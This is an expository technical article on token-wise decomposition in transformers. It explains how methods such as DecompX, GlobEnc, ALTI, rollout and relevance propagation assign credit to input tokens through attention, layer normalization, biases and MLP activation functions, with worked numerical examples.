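# Carrying token contributions through transformer MLPs, layer normalization and output heads

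## What it means to split a token's representation by source token

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, called the token's hidden vector. Each layer mixes information from other tokens into each vector, and the network then computes a prediction from one or more of the final vectors. By then, the vector for "film" in a review also carries information from "dull", "not" and the other words around it.

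Token decomposition separates that mixture by writing a hidden vector as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and following these parts through the network to the output. An analyst can then see how much each word contributed to a classifier's label for the review. Much of a transformer consists of additions and matrix multiplications, which can be carried out on each part separately. The MLPs, normalization steps and some output heads are nonlinear, so there is no obvious way to divide their outputs among the parts.

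### One layer of a transformer

Suppose the input has $n$ tokens. The network looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a vector that encodes the token's position, which gives the starting vectors $x_1^0,\dots,x_n^0$, each with $d$ entries. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines the rest of the network as a stack of layers followed by an output step. Layer $\ell$ turns the vectors $x_i^{\ell-1}$ into new vectors $x_i^{\ell}$ of the same number and size. Vectors are rows, so matrices multiply them from the right, and we omit the layer index when discussing a single layer.

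Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. For each position $i$, an attention head $h$ compares a vector computed from $x_i$ with a vector computed from every $x_j$ and turns the results into weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one over $j$. In models that generate text from left to right, positions after $i$ get weight zero. The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over positions and heads,

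$$\mathrm{Att}_i(X)=\sum_h\sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\,x_jW^h+b_{\mathrm{att}},$$

where $X$ is the whole sequence of vectors, $W^h$ is a learned matrix and $b_{\mathrm{att}}$ a learned constant vector, or bias.

The other main component is the MLP, a two-layer network that works on each position separately. Papers also call it the feed-forward network, FFN or FF. Given a vector $z$, it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z)=g(zW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2.$$

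Each entry of $zW_1+b_1$ is one neuron's pre-activation. The activation function $g$ acts on each entry separately. The simplest common choice is ReLU, $g(t)=\max(0,t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Around both components runs a residual connection, which adds a component's input to its output, so that each component updates the vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range:

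$$\mathrm{LN}(u)=\frac{u-m(u)}{s(u)}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Here $m(u)$ and $s(u)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $u$, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

Models differ in where the normalization sits. With $x_i'$ for the layer's output, the two main arrangements are

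$$\text{post-norm:}\quad z_i=\mathrm{LN}\big(x_i+\mathrm{Att}_i(X)\big),\qquad x_i'=\mathrm{LN}\big(z_i+\mathrm{MLP}(z_i)\big)$$

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad z_i=x_i+\mathrm{Att}_i\big(\mathrm{LN}(X)\big),\qquad x_i'=z_i+\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z_i)\big)$$

The original transformer was post-norm, and so are BERT and RoBERTa, the text encoders on which researchers developed most of the methods discussed below. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), which introduced GPT-2, moved the normalization to the input of each component (pre-norm) and added one more after the last block. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-norm as the standard choice in modern language models. One exception is Peri-LN, which normalizes both the input and the output of each component (*Stability of Transformers under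 Layer Normalization*, 2025).

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) locates the real difference between pre-norm and post-norm in the residual path. Both designs feed normalized vectors to attention and the MLP, but only post-norm also normalizes the running sum. This matters for a decomposition because a post-norm model rescales a token's early-layer contributions twice in every later layer, whereas a pre-norm model leaves them unchanged in the sum until the final normalization, while later layers add new contributions.

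After the last layer, an output head converts a hidden vector into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. A BERT classifier usually takes the vector of a special token at the start of the text and produces one logit per class. A language model takes the vector at the last position and produces one logit for each possible next token.

### Contribution vectors and completeness

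A token decomposition writes each hidden vector as

$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell},$$

a formula that Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, take as the basis of their method. The term $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the contribution vector of input token $k$ to position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Before the first layer the split is trivial, because no mixing has happened: $x_{i\leftarrow i}^{0}$ is the whole of $x_i^0$, and every other contribution is zero. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, start from the same point in pre-norm models of the Llama and Qwen families.

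For example, suppose two tokens have vectors $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,2)$, and there is one attention head whose matrix leaves vectors unchanged, with no bias or normalization. If position 2 gives weight 0.25 to token 1 and 0.75 to itself, attention produces $(0.25,\,1.5)$. The residual connection adds token 2's own vector, $(0,2)$, for a total of $(0.25,\,3.5)$. Token 1 contributes $(0.25,\,0)$ of this total and token 2 contributes $(0,\,3.5)$.

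The weights 0.25 and 0.75 depend on both tokens, but the calculation treats them as constants taken from the actual forward pass. The result is a breakdown of that forward pass, so it doesn't predict what the model would have computed without token 1, when the weights would have been different too.

A decomposition is complete if the contribution vectors add up exactly to the hidden vector. If completeness holds through to the output, the tokens' shares of a logit sum to that logit. Biases complicate this because a bias is a constant vector that comes from no token, so a method has to divide it among the tokens, carry it as a separate term, or give up exact sums. Completeness also doesn't guarantee that a decomposition explains anything, since a rule that assigned every hidden vector entirely to the first word of the text would be complete.

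### Contribution maps and rollout

Every layer has $n^2$ contribution vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of entries, which is too much to look at. Researchers usually replace each vector with one number, most often its length $\lVert x_{i\leftarrow k}\rVert$, and arrange the numbers in a contribution map (some papers call it a refined attention map), a table with a row for each output position and a column for each token. They often draw these maps for a single layer. The columns then represent the vectors entering that layer, which already mix information from several tokens, rather than the original tokens.

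Getting from single layers back to the original tokens takes a further step. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout, which multiplies the layers' maps together. They worked with attention weights alone: for each layer they averaged the weights over heads into a matrix $A$ and formed $\hat A=0.5A+0.5I$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection. With three tokens and two layers, the share of token 1 in position 1 is then

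$$\hat A^{2}_{11}\hat A^{1}_{11}+\hat A^{2}_{12}\hat A^{1}_{21}+\hat A^{2}_{13}\hat A^{1}_{31},$$

where the superscripts number the layers and each product is one route by which token 1 can reach position 1. In a six-layer model trained to tell whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema compared these shares with the effect of blanking out each word. The average rank correlation at the last layer was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention weights. The advantage was much smaller in a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where they compared with input gradients instead and found 0.13 against 0.09.

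Rollout loses information even with better maps, because it tracks the lengths of contributions but not their directions. Suppose token 1 contributes $(1,0)$ to one position and $(-1,0)$ to another, and the next layer averages the two positions. The contributions cancel, but rollout multiplies and adds their lengths, both equal to 1, and reports a substantial share for token 1. To avoid this loss, *DecompX* (Modarressi et al.) carries whole vectors from layer to layer.

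### How an MLP can reweight tokens

An MLP processes each position separately, but it can still change how much each token contributes, because attention has already mixed several tokens into the vector at that position. Suppose that vector is $z_i=(3,1)$, with $(3,0)$ from token 1 and $(0,1)$ from token 2, and the MLP has two ReLU neurons and no biases. The first neuron multiplies the first entry by $-1$, giving a pre-activation of $-3$ and an output of 0. The second multiplies the second entry by 4, giving an output of 4. If $W_2$ returns each neuron's output to its own entry, the MLP produces $(0,4)$, and the residual connection brings the total to $(3,5)$. Token 1 still contributes 3, but token 2's contribution has grown from 1 to 5 and is now the larger.

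A plain matrix can also stretch one direction more than another, but with an activation function, the amount of stretching depends on the whole vector. If token 1 had contributed $(-3,0)$, the inactive neuron would have output 3.

In this example each neuron drew on a single token, which made the credit easy to assign. Ordinary neurons draw on many tokens at once. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from token 1 and $-2$ from token 2. Then

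$$g(3+(-2))=1,\qquad g(3)+g(-2)=3+0=3.$$

For a nonlinear function $g$, $g\big(\sum_j x_j\big)\neq\sum_j g(x_j)$ in general, so running each contribution vector through the MLP separately gives pieces that do not add up to the MLP's output. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) identifies this inequality as the obstacle to including MLPs.

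Other ways of dividing the output of 1 do add up. Token 1 and token 2 could get 3 and $-2$, 2 and $-1$, or 1 and 0. The last division assigns token 2 no effect, although the neuron would have produced 3 without it. All of these divisions satisfy completeness, so choosing among them requires a further assumption.

### How the MLP came to be left out

These methods grew out of doubts about attention weights, which many researchers had treated as direct measures of importance. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that attention sums weighted vectors, so a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. They proposed measuring the length of the weighted, transformed vector, which is called norm-based analysis. BERT's separator token, for example, draws very large weights, but the vectors those weights multiply tend to be short, with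 a rank correlation of $-0.69$ between weight and length.

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the analysis to the residual connection and layer normalization around attention. They measured how much of a position's output comes from other positions rather than from its own earlier vector. For BERT-base, the average share from other positions was 97.1% when computed from attention weights alone, 48.6% under the equal split that rollout assumes, and 18.8% when computed from the actual vectors, the residual connection and the normalization. The estimate therefore depended heavily on components that earlier analyses had ignored or filled in by assumption. Kobayashi and colleagues left the feed-forward network for future work.

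Two methods from 2022 built whole-model attributions on this basis. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, added the second residual connection and the second normalization of each BERT layer and combined layers by rollout. They dropped the MLP's own output from the contributions, on the ground that its activation function allows no linear decomposition, and approximated the contribution of the layer's $j$-th input as

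$$x'_{i\leftarrow j}\approx\frac{z_{i\leftarrow j}-m(z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s\big(z_i+\mathrm{MLP}(z_i)\big)}\odot\gamma.$$

The MLP affects the contributions only through the denominator, which is the same for every $j$. It therefore scales all the contributions to a position by the same factor and cannot change their order, which rules out the kind of reweighting in the $(3,5)$ example.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando et al., 2022) presents ALTI, which tracks token contributions only through the attention block. ALTI scores a contribution vector by its distance from the block's output instead of by its length, and it too multiplies the layers' maps. Both methods therefore assume that the MLP preserves the proportions in which tokens contribute to its input. This is a strong assumption, because the MLP holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters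 in typical models such as BERT and GPT, according to a 2023 estimate by Kobayashi and colleagues.

Two questions remain. The first is how to split the nonlinear steps, since completeness allows many different splits. The second is whether including those steps changes which tokens come out as important, which has to be measured. Even if an MLP can reweight tokens, it may have little effect on the layer's output, because the residual connection and normalization around it may offset the reweighting. Kobayashi and colleagues observed a tendency toward such offsetting in trained models.

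## Attention, layer normalization and biases: what splits exactly and what is held fixed

Attention and layer normalization are nonlinear, but each becomes linear if we hold some values from the forward pass fixed. These are the attention weights for attention and the vector's standard deviation for normalization. Ordinary algebra then splits the output into token contributions, except for the biases, which need separate treatment. The fixed values themselves depend on the tokens, but the split gives a token no credit for affecting the output by changing them.

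### Attention with fixed weights

Suppose the vectors entering a layer are already split, so that $x_j=\sum_k x_{j\leftarrow k}$. Substituting this into the attention formula and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\mathrm{Att}_i(X)=\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^h_{ij}\Big(\sum_k x_{j\leftarrow k}\Big)W^h+b_{\mathrm{att}}=\sum_k\Big(\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^h_{ij}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}W^h\Big)+b_{\mathrm{att}}.$$

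$j$ is the position that attention reads from, and $k$ is the input token whose information is stored at that position. The two coincide only in the first layer. With the sum over $k$ outermost, the bracket is token $k$'s contribution to the attention output at position $i$, summed over every position that already holds information from $k$. The residual connection then adds $x_{i\leftarrow k}$, token $k$'s existing contribution at position $i$. Modarressi and colleagues use this reordering in BERT, and Hong and colleagues use it in pre-norm models, where the normalized contributions replace $x_{j\leftarrow k}$.

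A second layer added to the earlier two-token example shows the gathering at work. After the first layer, position 2 held $(0.25,\,3.5)$, with $(0.25,\,0)$ from token 1 and $(0,\,3.5)$ from token 2. If the model reads from left to right, position 1 attended only to itself and now holds $(2,0)$, all of it from token 1. Let position 2 give weight 0.5 to each position in the second layer, with the same identity matrix. Token 1's contribution to the attention output is

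$$0.5\,(2,0)+0.5\,(0.25,0)=(1.125,\,0),$$

and the residual connection raises it to $(1.375,\,0)$. Token 2 ends with $(0,\,5.25)$. The two add up to $(1.375,\,5.25)$, which is what the layer computes without any decomposition. Token 1 reached position 2 by two routes, once directly from position 1 and once through what position 2 had read a layer earlier, and the algebra adds them as vectors.

### Influence on where attention goes

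A token also helps to determine the weights $\alpha^h_{ij}$, and fixing them leaves this influence out of its contribution. Suppose a position gives weight 0.25 to a token whose transformed vector is $(4,0)$ and weight 0.75 to a separator token whose transformed vector is zero. The attention output is $(1,0)$, and all of it is credited to the first token. Without the separator, the first token would get the full weight and the output would be $(4,0)$, so the separator cuts the output to a quarter of that size even though its contribution vector is zero. BERT's separator token comes close to this case because it has large weights and short vectors.

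*XAI for Transformers* (2022) describes the same two routes in terms of gradients. An attention head's output depends on a token both directly and through the attention weights, which act as gates. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it, follows both routes. Its attributions therefore may not add up to the output, and some heads can get too much or too little credit. Holding the attention weights fixed removes the second route, so the attributions add up to the output again.

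On some prompts, the second route is most of what a reader would want explained. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier work in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had traced influences between features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activity, while freezing both attention patterns and normalization denominators. For this prompt, the trace led directly from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". This shows that the model copied the name, but not why attention picked out that name.

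To find out, Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores themselves. A score is the number that a head computes for a pair of positions before the softmax function turns all the scores into weights. It is linear in the vector at each of the two positions, so splitting both vectors gives a sum over pairs. Written for tokens, and leaving aside biases and normalization, that is

$$\mathrm{score}_{ij}=x_iW_{QK}x_j^{\top}=\sum_k\sum_l x_{i\leftarrow k}\,W_{QK}\,x_{j\leftarrow l}^{\top},$$

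where $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads looked for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", only inside the score calculation of selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. The word "Aunt" therefore helped to steer attention, and a token decomposition with fixed weights would give it nothing for doing so. It could still earn credit for any part of its own vector that attention carried along.

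But splitting the scores doesn't by itself produce a fuller token decomposition. Each term belongs to a pair of tokens, so a further rule would have to divide it between them. The softmax also makes positions compete, so a position can gain weight simply because the scores elsewhere are low. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves this competition to manual inspection. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by attributing the actual attention weight, softmax included. Its method traces which components cause a head to attend where it does, whereas the token decompositions discussed here keep the weights fixed.

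### Layer normalization with a fixed standard deviation

Suppose the input to layer normalization is $z=\sum_k z_k$, with one part for each token. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, $m(z)=\sum_k m(z_k)$, so the numerator of the normalization formula splits without any assumption:

$$z-m(z)=\sum_k\big(z_k-m(z_k)\big).$$

The standard deviation doesn't split in this way, since $s(z_1+z_2)$ generally differs from $s(z_1)+s(z_2)$. But it is a single number for the whole vector, so every part can share it as a divisor:

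$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\sum_k\frac{z_k-m(z_k)}{s(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this formula in 2021 as a "distributive law" for layer normalization, and later decompositions adopted it. Each part has to be divided by $s(z)$. If each were divided by its own standard deviation, a very short contribution would become about as large as a very long one, and the parts would no longer add up.

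RMSNorm leaves out the mean, which makes the split shorter. For a vector with $d$ entries,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)=\sum_k\frac{z_k}{\mathrm{RMS}(z)}\odot\gamma,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(z)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\lVert z\rVert^2}.$$

The shared divisor doesn't change the proportions among tokens, but the other operations can. Subtracting the mean removes a contribution whose entries are all equal, such as $(2,2,2)$. A small entry in $\gamma$ shrinks the contributions of the tokens that add most to the matching coordinate, which is one way normalization offsets the MLP in trained models.

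### A worked example

Let two tokens each contribute $(3,0,0)$, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. The whole vector is $(6,0,0)$ and its mean is 2, so the numerator is $(4,-2,-2)$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(16+4+4)/3}=\sqrt 8\approx 2.83$, which gives

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)\approx(1.41,\,-0.71,\,-0.71).$$

Each token's part of the numerator is $(2,-1,-1)$. Dividing by the same 2.83 gives each token about $(0.71,\,-0.35,\,-0.35)$, half of the output.

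Removing the second token leaves the vector $(3,0,0)$. The numerator is then $(2,-1,-1)$ and the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt 2\approx1.41$, so the output is again $(1.41,\,-0.71,\,-0.71)$. The decomposition assigned half of the output to a token whose removal does not change the output. The same happens with RMSNorm, whose output is $(1.73,\,0,\,0)$ with one token or two.

This happens because normalization discards the vector's length (apart from a tiny constant that real models add to avoid division by zero). Both contributions point in the same direction, so removing one only shortens the sum. A small step along $(3,0,0)$ also leaves the output unchanged, so Gradient × Input would assign both tokens zero, and the attributions would not add up to the output.

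Contributions in different directions produce a second kind of mismatch. Suppose token 1 contributes $(3,0,0)$ and token 2 contributes $(0,4,0)$ to an RMSNorm. Token 1's part of the output is about $(1.04,\,0,\,0)$. Without token 2, it rises to about $(1.73,\,0,\,0)$ because the denominator is smaller. The decomposition does not attribute this effect to token 2.

### What "exact" means

Kobayashi and colleagues describe their decomposition of the attention block as exact. In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) say the same of a decomposition of whole models in the GPT family. Both are correct that the parts and bias terms, computed with the attention weights and standard deviations of a given forward pass, add up to that pass's vectors, apart from rounding. The parts don't give the exact effect of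 deleting a token, because deletion can also change those weights and standard deviations.

The difference matters when a method subtracts a contribution. Oh and Schuler measure a word's importance by subtracting its part from the logits and computing how much the log probability of the next word changes. This needs only one forward pass. But the subtraction keeps every attention weight and standard deviation that the model computed with the word present, so the probabilities are generally not those the model would give for the text without that word.

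Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much the fixed denominator matters at the final normalization of GPT-2 Small. They worked with the outputs of attention heads instead of tokens, but the algebra is the same. Let $r$ be the final hidden vector, $c$ one head's part of it, and $W_U$ the matrix that converts the normalized vector into logits. They compared

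$$\underbrace{\Big(\frac{c-m(c)}{s(r)}\odot\gamma\Big)W_U}_{\text{denominator held fixed}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\underbrace{\mathrm{LN}(r)\,W_U-\mathrm{LN}(r-c)\,W_U}_{\text{denominator recomputed}}$$

for the logit of the correct next token, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the recomputed effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

The researchers then replaced every standard deviation in the model with a constant, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. The gap fell to zero, as expected from the algebra, while a model fine-tuned with its normalization intact had a gap of 58%. These percentages show that the mismatch in the worked example is large in at least one trained model, but they are not an error rate for token decompositions, which pass through two normalizations in every layer as well as the final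 one. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping internal vectors between prompts, and found it no more accurate without normalization, so normalization is not the only obstacle.

The mismatch also tends to go in a particular direction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined why removing an attention head often changes the output less than the head's direct contribution would suggest. Let $S$ be the normalization factor before removal, $S'$ the factor afterwards, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ the change in the head's contribution to the logit when the factor stays at $S$. For a head in the last layer whose output affects only the final vector,

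$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

In the worked example, $S/S'=2$ and removing a token takes away half of any logit $L$ read from the output. The formula gives $(2-1)L+2(-L/2)=0$, so amplifying what remains completely cancels the loss.

Real heads rarely line up this perfectly with the rest of the vector, but many do partly. For one head in the language model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most to the correct answer, setting its output to zero always shrank the factor, and replacing its output with that from unrelated text did so on 91% of those tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of the compensation they observed, and note that RMSNorm produces it too. A decomposition with a fixed denominator will therefore often predict a larger drop than removing a contribution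 causes, especially when the contribution lines up with the rest of the vector.

### Biases

Biases enter in attention ($b_{\mathrm{att}}$), in layer normalization ($\beta$), twice in the MLP ($b_1$ and $b_2$), and often in the output head. The attention bias combines two others. Each head adds a bias $b_V^h$ to the vectors it reads before multiplying them by an output matrix $W_O^h$, and the module adds $b_O$ at the end. Since a head's weights sum to one, its $b_V^h$ arrives in full no matter where the head attends:

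$$b_{\mathrm{att}}=\sum_h b_V^hW_O^h+b_O.$$

Hong and colleagues write their equations for RMSNorm models without bias terms, so no bias is left over to assign to tokens. For models with biases, such as BERT and GPT-2, a decomposition needs a rule for assigning them.

The simplest rule is to drop the biases from the decomposition. The contributions then no longer sum to the hidden vector, and the token scores no longer sum to the logit. This does little harm when only the comparison between tokens matters. For instance, Kobayashi and colleagues ignored $\beta$ in 2021 because it affected neither of the two quantities they compared, a token's own contribution and that of its context. They kept $b_V^h$ inside each token's term, where the attention weight multiplies it. This divides the bias among tokens in proportion to attention, so a token with a large weight and a short vector receives much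 of it.

A second option is to carry the biases as a separate contributor, much like an extra token. Kobayashi and colleagues did this for a whole layer in their 2023 paper on feed-forward blocks, and Oh and Schuler did it for whole models. The bias vector $\bar b_i$ at each position starts at zero and passes through the same operations as the token contributions, picking up new biases on the way. In normalization and attention, its updates are

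$$\bar b_i\;\to\;\frac{\bar b_i-m(\bar b_i)}{s(x_i)}\odot\gamma+\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar b_i\;\to\;\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^h_{ij}\,\bar b_jW^h+b_{\mathrm{att}},$$

and the residual connection adds the earlier bias vector back in, as it does for tokens. This rule keeps the total exact without assigning a constant to any word. The accumulated vector is no longer a constant, though, because the weights and standard deviations that transform it depend on the text. Oh and Schuler accordingly call it a "bias-like" term. Part of what appears under this heading is therefore specific to the sentence, even though no token receives credit for it.

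Modarressi and colleagues chose a third option in DecompX and divide every bias among the tokens. Their rule, AbsDot, sets the shares by the absolute dot product between the bias $b$ and each contribution vector $z_k$:

$$\omega_k=\frac{|b\cdot z_k|}{\sum_l|b\cdot z_l|},\qquad z_k\;\to\;z_k+\omega_k b.$$

The shares sum to one, so the contributions add up to the full vector. The researchers reason that a bias should matter most for contributions that are long and point in its direction. If the shares depended on direction alone, a padding token whose contribution has almost no length could receive a large share. The only other support they cite for the rule is preliminary results.

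For example, let $z_1=(3,0)$, $z_2=(-1,2)$ and $b=(2,0)$. The dot products are 6 and $-2$, so AbsDot gives three-quarters of the bias to token 1 and a quarter to token 2.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Separate bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the bias | $(3,0)$ | $(-1,2)$ | none | $(2,2)$ |
| Keep it separate | $(3,0)$ | $(-1,2)$ | $(2,0)$ | $(4,2)$ |
| AbsDot | $(4.5,\,0)$ | $(-0.5,\,2)$ | none | $(4,2)$ |

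Token 2 points against the bias in the first entry, yet it receives a positive share. AbsDot uses absolute values, so its shares are never negative, and a vector that opposes the bias gets the same share as an equally long one that agrees with it to the same degree. This fits poorly with the argument from alignment. But keeping the signs would make the shares here 1.5 and $-0.5$, and shares would grow without limit as the positive and negative dot products came closer to cancelling.

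The choice can reverse the sign of a token's score. Suppose a logit equals the first entry. Token 2 then scores $-1$ if the bias is left out of its contribution and $-0.5$ under AbsDot. With a larger bias of $(6,0)$ the shares stay the same, but token 2's score becomes $-1+1.5=0.5$, so it now counts for the class instead of against it. Modarressi and colleagues present this shift of the zero point as an advantage. In their example from a natural-language-inference task, the order of the tokens is the same with and without biases, and they argue that including the biases shows which tokens support the predicted label and which oppose it. The calculation above suggests caution about tokens with scores near zero, because their sign may come from the sharing rule. Rankings seem less sensitive, since including biases made only a slight difference in DecompX's masking tests.

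For attention and layer normalization, dropping the biases or keeping them in a separate term gives each token the same contribution vector, as long as no bias is included in the token terms. Both rules take the attention weights and standard deviations from the full forward pass, and they differ only in whether they report the biases' contribution. The bias $b_1$ inside the MLP is harder to separate, because the model adds it before the activation function, where it can determine whether a neuron responds to the tokens.

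## Splitting a neuron's output in proportion to its input

The activation function is the only nonlinear step in an MLP, so a rule for dividing a single neuron's output among tokens is enough to carry a token decomposition through the whole MLP. The proportional rule gives each token the same share of the output as it contributed to the pre-activation. Modarressi and colleagues use this rule in DecompX. Kobayashi and colleagues derived their own split from integrated gradients and regard the DecompX split as an approximation, but the two splits are the same.

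### A line through the origin

Let $z=\sum_k z_k$ be the vector entering the MLP at some position, with one part for each token. Take a single neuron, whose incoming weights form the column $w$ of $W_1$. Token $k$ supplies the number $a_k=z_kw$, and if we leave the bias aside for now, the pre-activation is $S=\sum_k a_k$. DecompX replaces the activation function $g$ by the straight line through the origin and the point $(S,\,g(S))$. That line has slope

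$$\theta=\frac{g(S)}{S},$$

and token $k$ receives $\theta a_k$. The contributions add up to the neuron's output because

$$\sum_k\theta a_k=\theta S=g(S).$$

The line may be a poor substitute for $g$ at other inputs, but the decomposition uses it only at $S$, where the two agree.

For a whole MLP there is one slope per neuron. With $\theta$ now standing for the vector of all these slopes, token $k$ contributes

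$$\big(\theta\odot(z_kW_1)\big)W_2$$

to the output, apart from biases. All tokens at a position share the same slopes, so at that position the MLP acts like an ordinary matrix. Another position has a different pre-activation at each neuron, and therefore a different matrix.

In the earlier example with $z=(3,1)$, the two ReLU neurons had pre-activations of $-3$ and 4. Their slopes are 0 and 1, so token 1 gets nothing from the MLP and token 2 gets $(0,4)$, as before. The rule also covers the case left open earlier, where a ReLU neuron receives 3 from token 1 and $-2$ from token 2. The slope is 1, so the tokens get 3 and $-2$. If token 2 had supplied $-4$ instead, the slope would be 0 and neither token would get anything.

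### Holding the gate fixed

BERT and RoBERTa use an activation called GELU, which multiplies its input by $\Phi(S)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $S$. SiLU, common in newer language models, uses the logistic sigmoid in place of $\Phi$. Dividing by $S$ leaves only the multiplier:

| Activation | $g(S)$ | Slope $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,S)$ | 1 if $S>0$, 0 if $S<0$ |
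| GELU | $S\,\Phi(S)$ | $\Phi(S)$ |
| SiLU | $S/(1+e^{-S})$ | $1/(1+e^{-S})$ |

In each case the slope is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the pre-activation passes. The proportional rule takes the gate's value from the forward pass and treats it as a constant, just as the decomposition already treats attention weights and standard deviations. It has the same limitation, too. A token gets credit for what it sends through the gate but none for opening or closing it. (Many newer models also multiply the activation's output by a second linear signal, and dividing that product takes a further rule.)

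Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods, produces the same split. It starts with the output score and distributes it backward, layer by layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how it handles an MLP. The score passes back through the activation function unchanged, which is called the identity rule. The linear layer below then divides the score among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied. If the score arriving at a neuron is its output $g(S)$, token $k$ receives $(a_k/S)\,g(S)$, which is $\theta a_k$ again. According to the same paper, early versions of relevance propagation for transformers left out the MLPs, much as the vector-based methods did.

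Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this kind of propagation is equivalent to Gradient × Input with $g(S)/S$ in place of the derivative at each activation function. Software that computes gradients can therefore produce every token's score for one logit in a single backward pass, without carrying a separate vector for each token. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, still uses this split, applying the identity rule to GELU and also holding attention weights and normalization denominators fixed.

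### What the activation function has to satisfy

Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and is monotonic, meaning that it never decreases as its input grows.

The assumption that $g(0)=0$ is necessary for sensible results. The logistic sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero. If a sigmoid neuron receives 1 from one token and $-0.99$ from another, its pre-activation is 0.01 and its output is about 0.50, so the slope is about 50. The tokens would get roughly 50.2 and $-49.7$, which sum to the output but are far too large for a function that never exceeds 1. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation gave no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoid or softplus activations, and suspected that this was the cause. When $g(0)=0$ and $g$ has a derivative there, the slope instead approaches $g'(0)$ as $S$ approaches zero, which is one half for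 GELU and SiLU.

GELU violates the assumption of monotonicity. As $S$ increases from large negative values, GELU falls from almost zero to about $-0.17$ near $S=-0.75$, then rises. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge this and set it aside because the values are small. Completeness does not require monotonicity, since $\theta S=g(S)$ holds at every nonzero $S$. Monotonicity would guarantee that the slope $\theta$ is never negative, so that a token's contribution to the output never has the opposite sign from its contribution to the pre-activation. GELU has that property anyway because its slope, $\Phi(S)$, is always positive.

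The GELU curve has a negative slope in that region, about $-0.085$ at $S=-2$, where the gate is 0.023. If two tokens contributed 1 and $-3$ to $S$, ordinary Gradient × Input would assign them $-0.09$ and 0.26. These total 0.17, but the neuron's output is $-0.05$.

### Integrated gradients give the same split

Kobayashi and colleagues start from integrated gradients, which explains a function's value at an input $a$ by comparison with a baseline input $a'$. The input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, and each component's attribution collects the gradient along the way:

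$$\mathrm{IG}_k=(a_k-a'_k)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}\big(a'+t(a-a')\big)\,dt.$$

The attributions add up to $f(a)-f(a')$. In their paper on feed-forward blocks, the researchers apply the method to the activation function alone. They treat it as a function of the tokens' separate contributions,

$$\tilde g(a_1,\dots,a_n)=g(a_1+\dots+a_n),$$

with a baseline of all zeros. Since $g(0)=0$, the attributions sum to the neuron's output. The matrix $W_2$, the residual connection and the normalization then act on the parts as usual.

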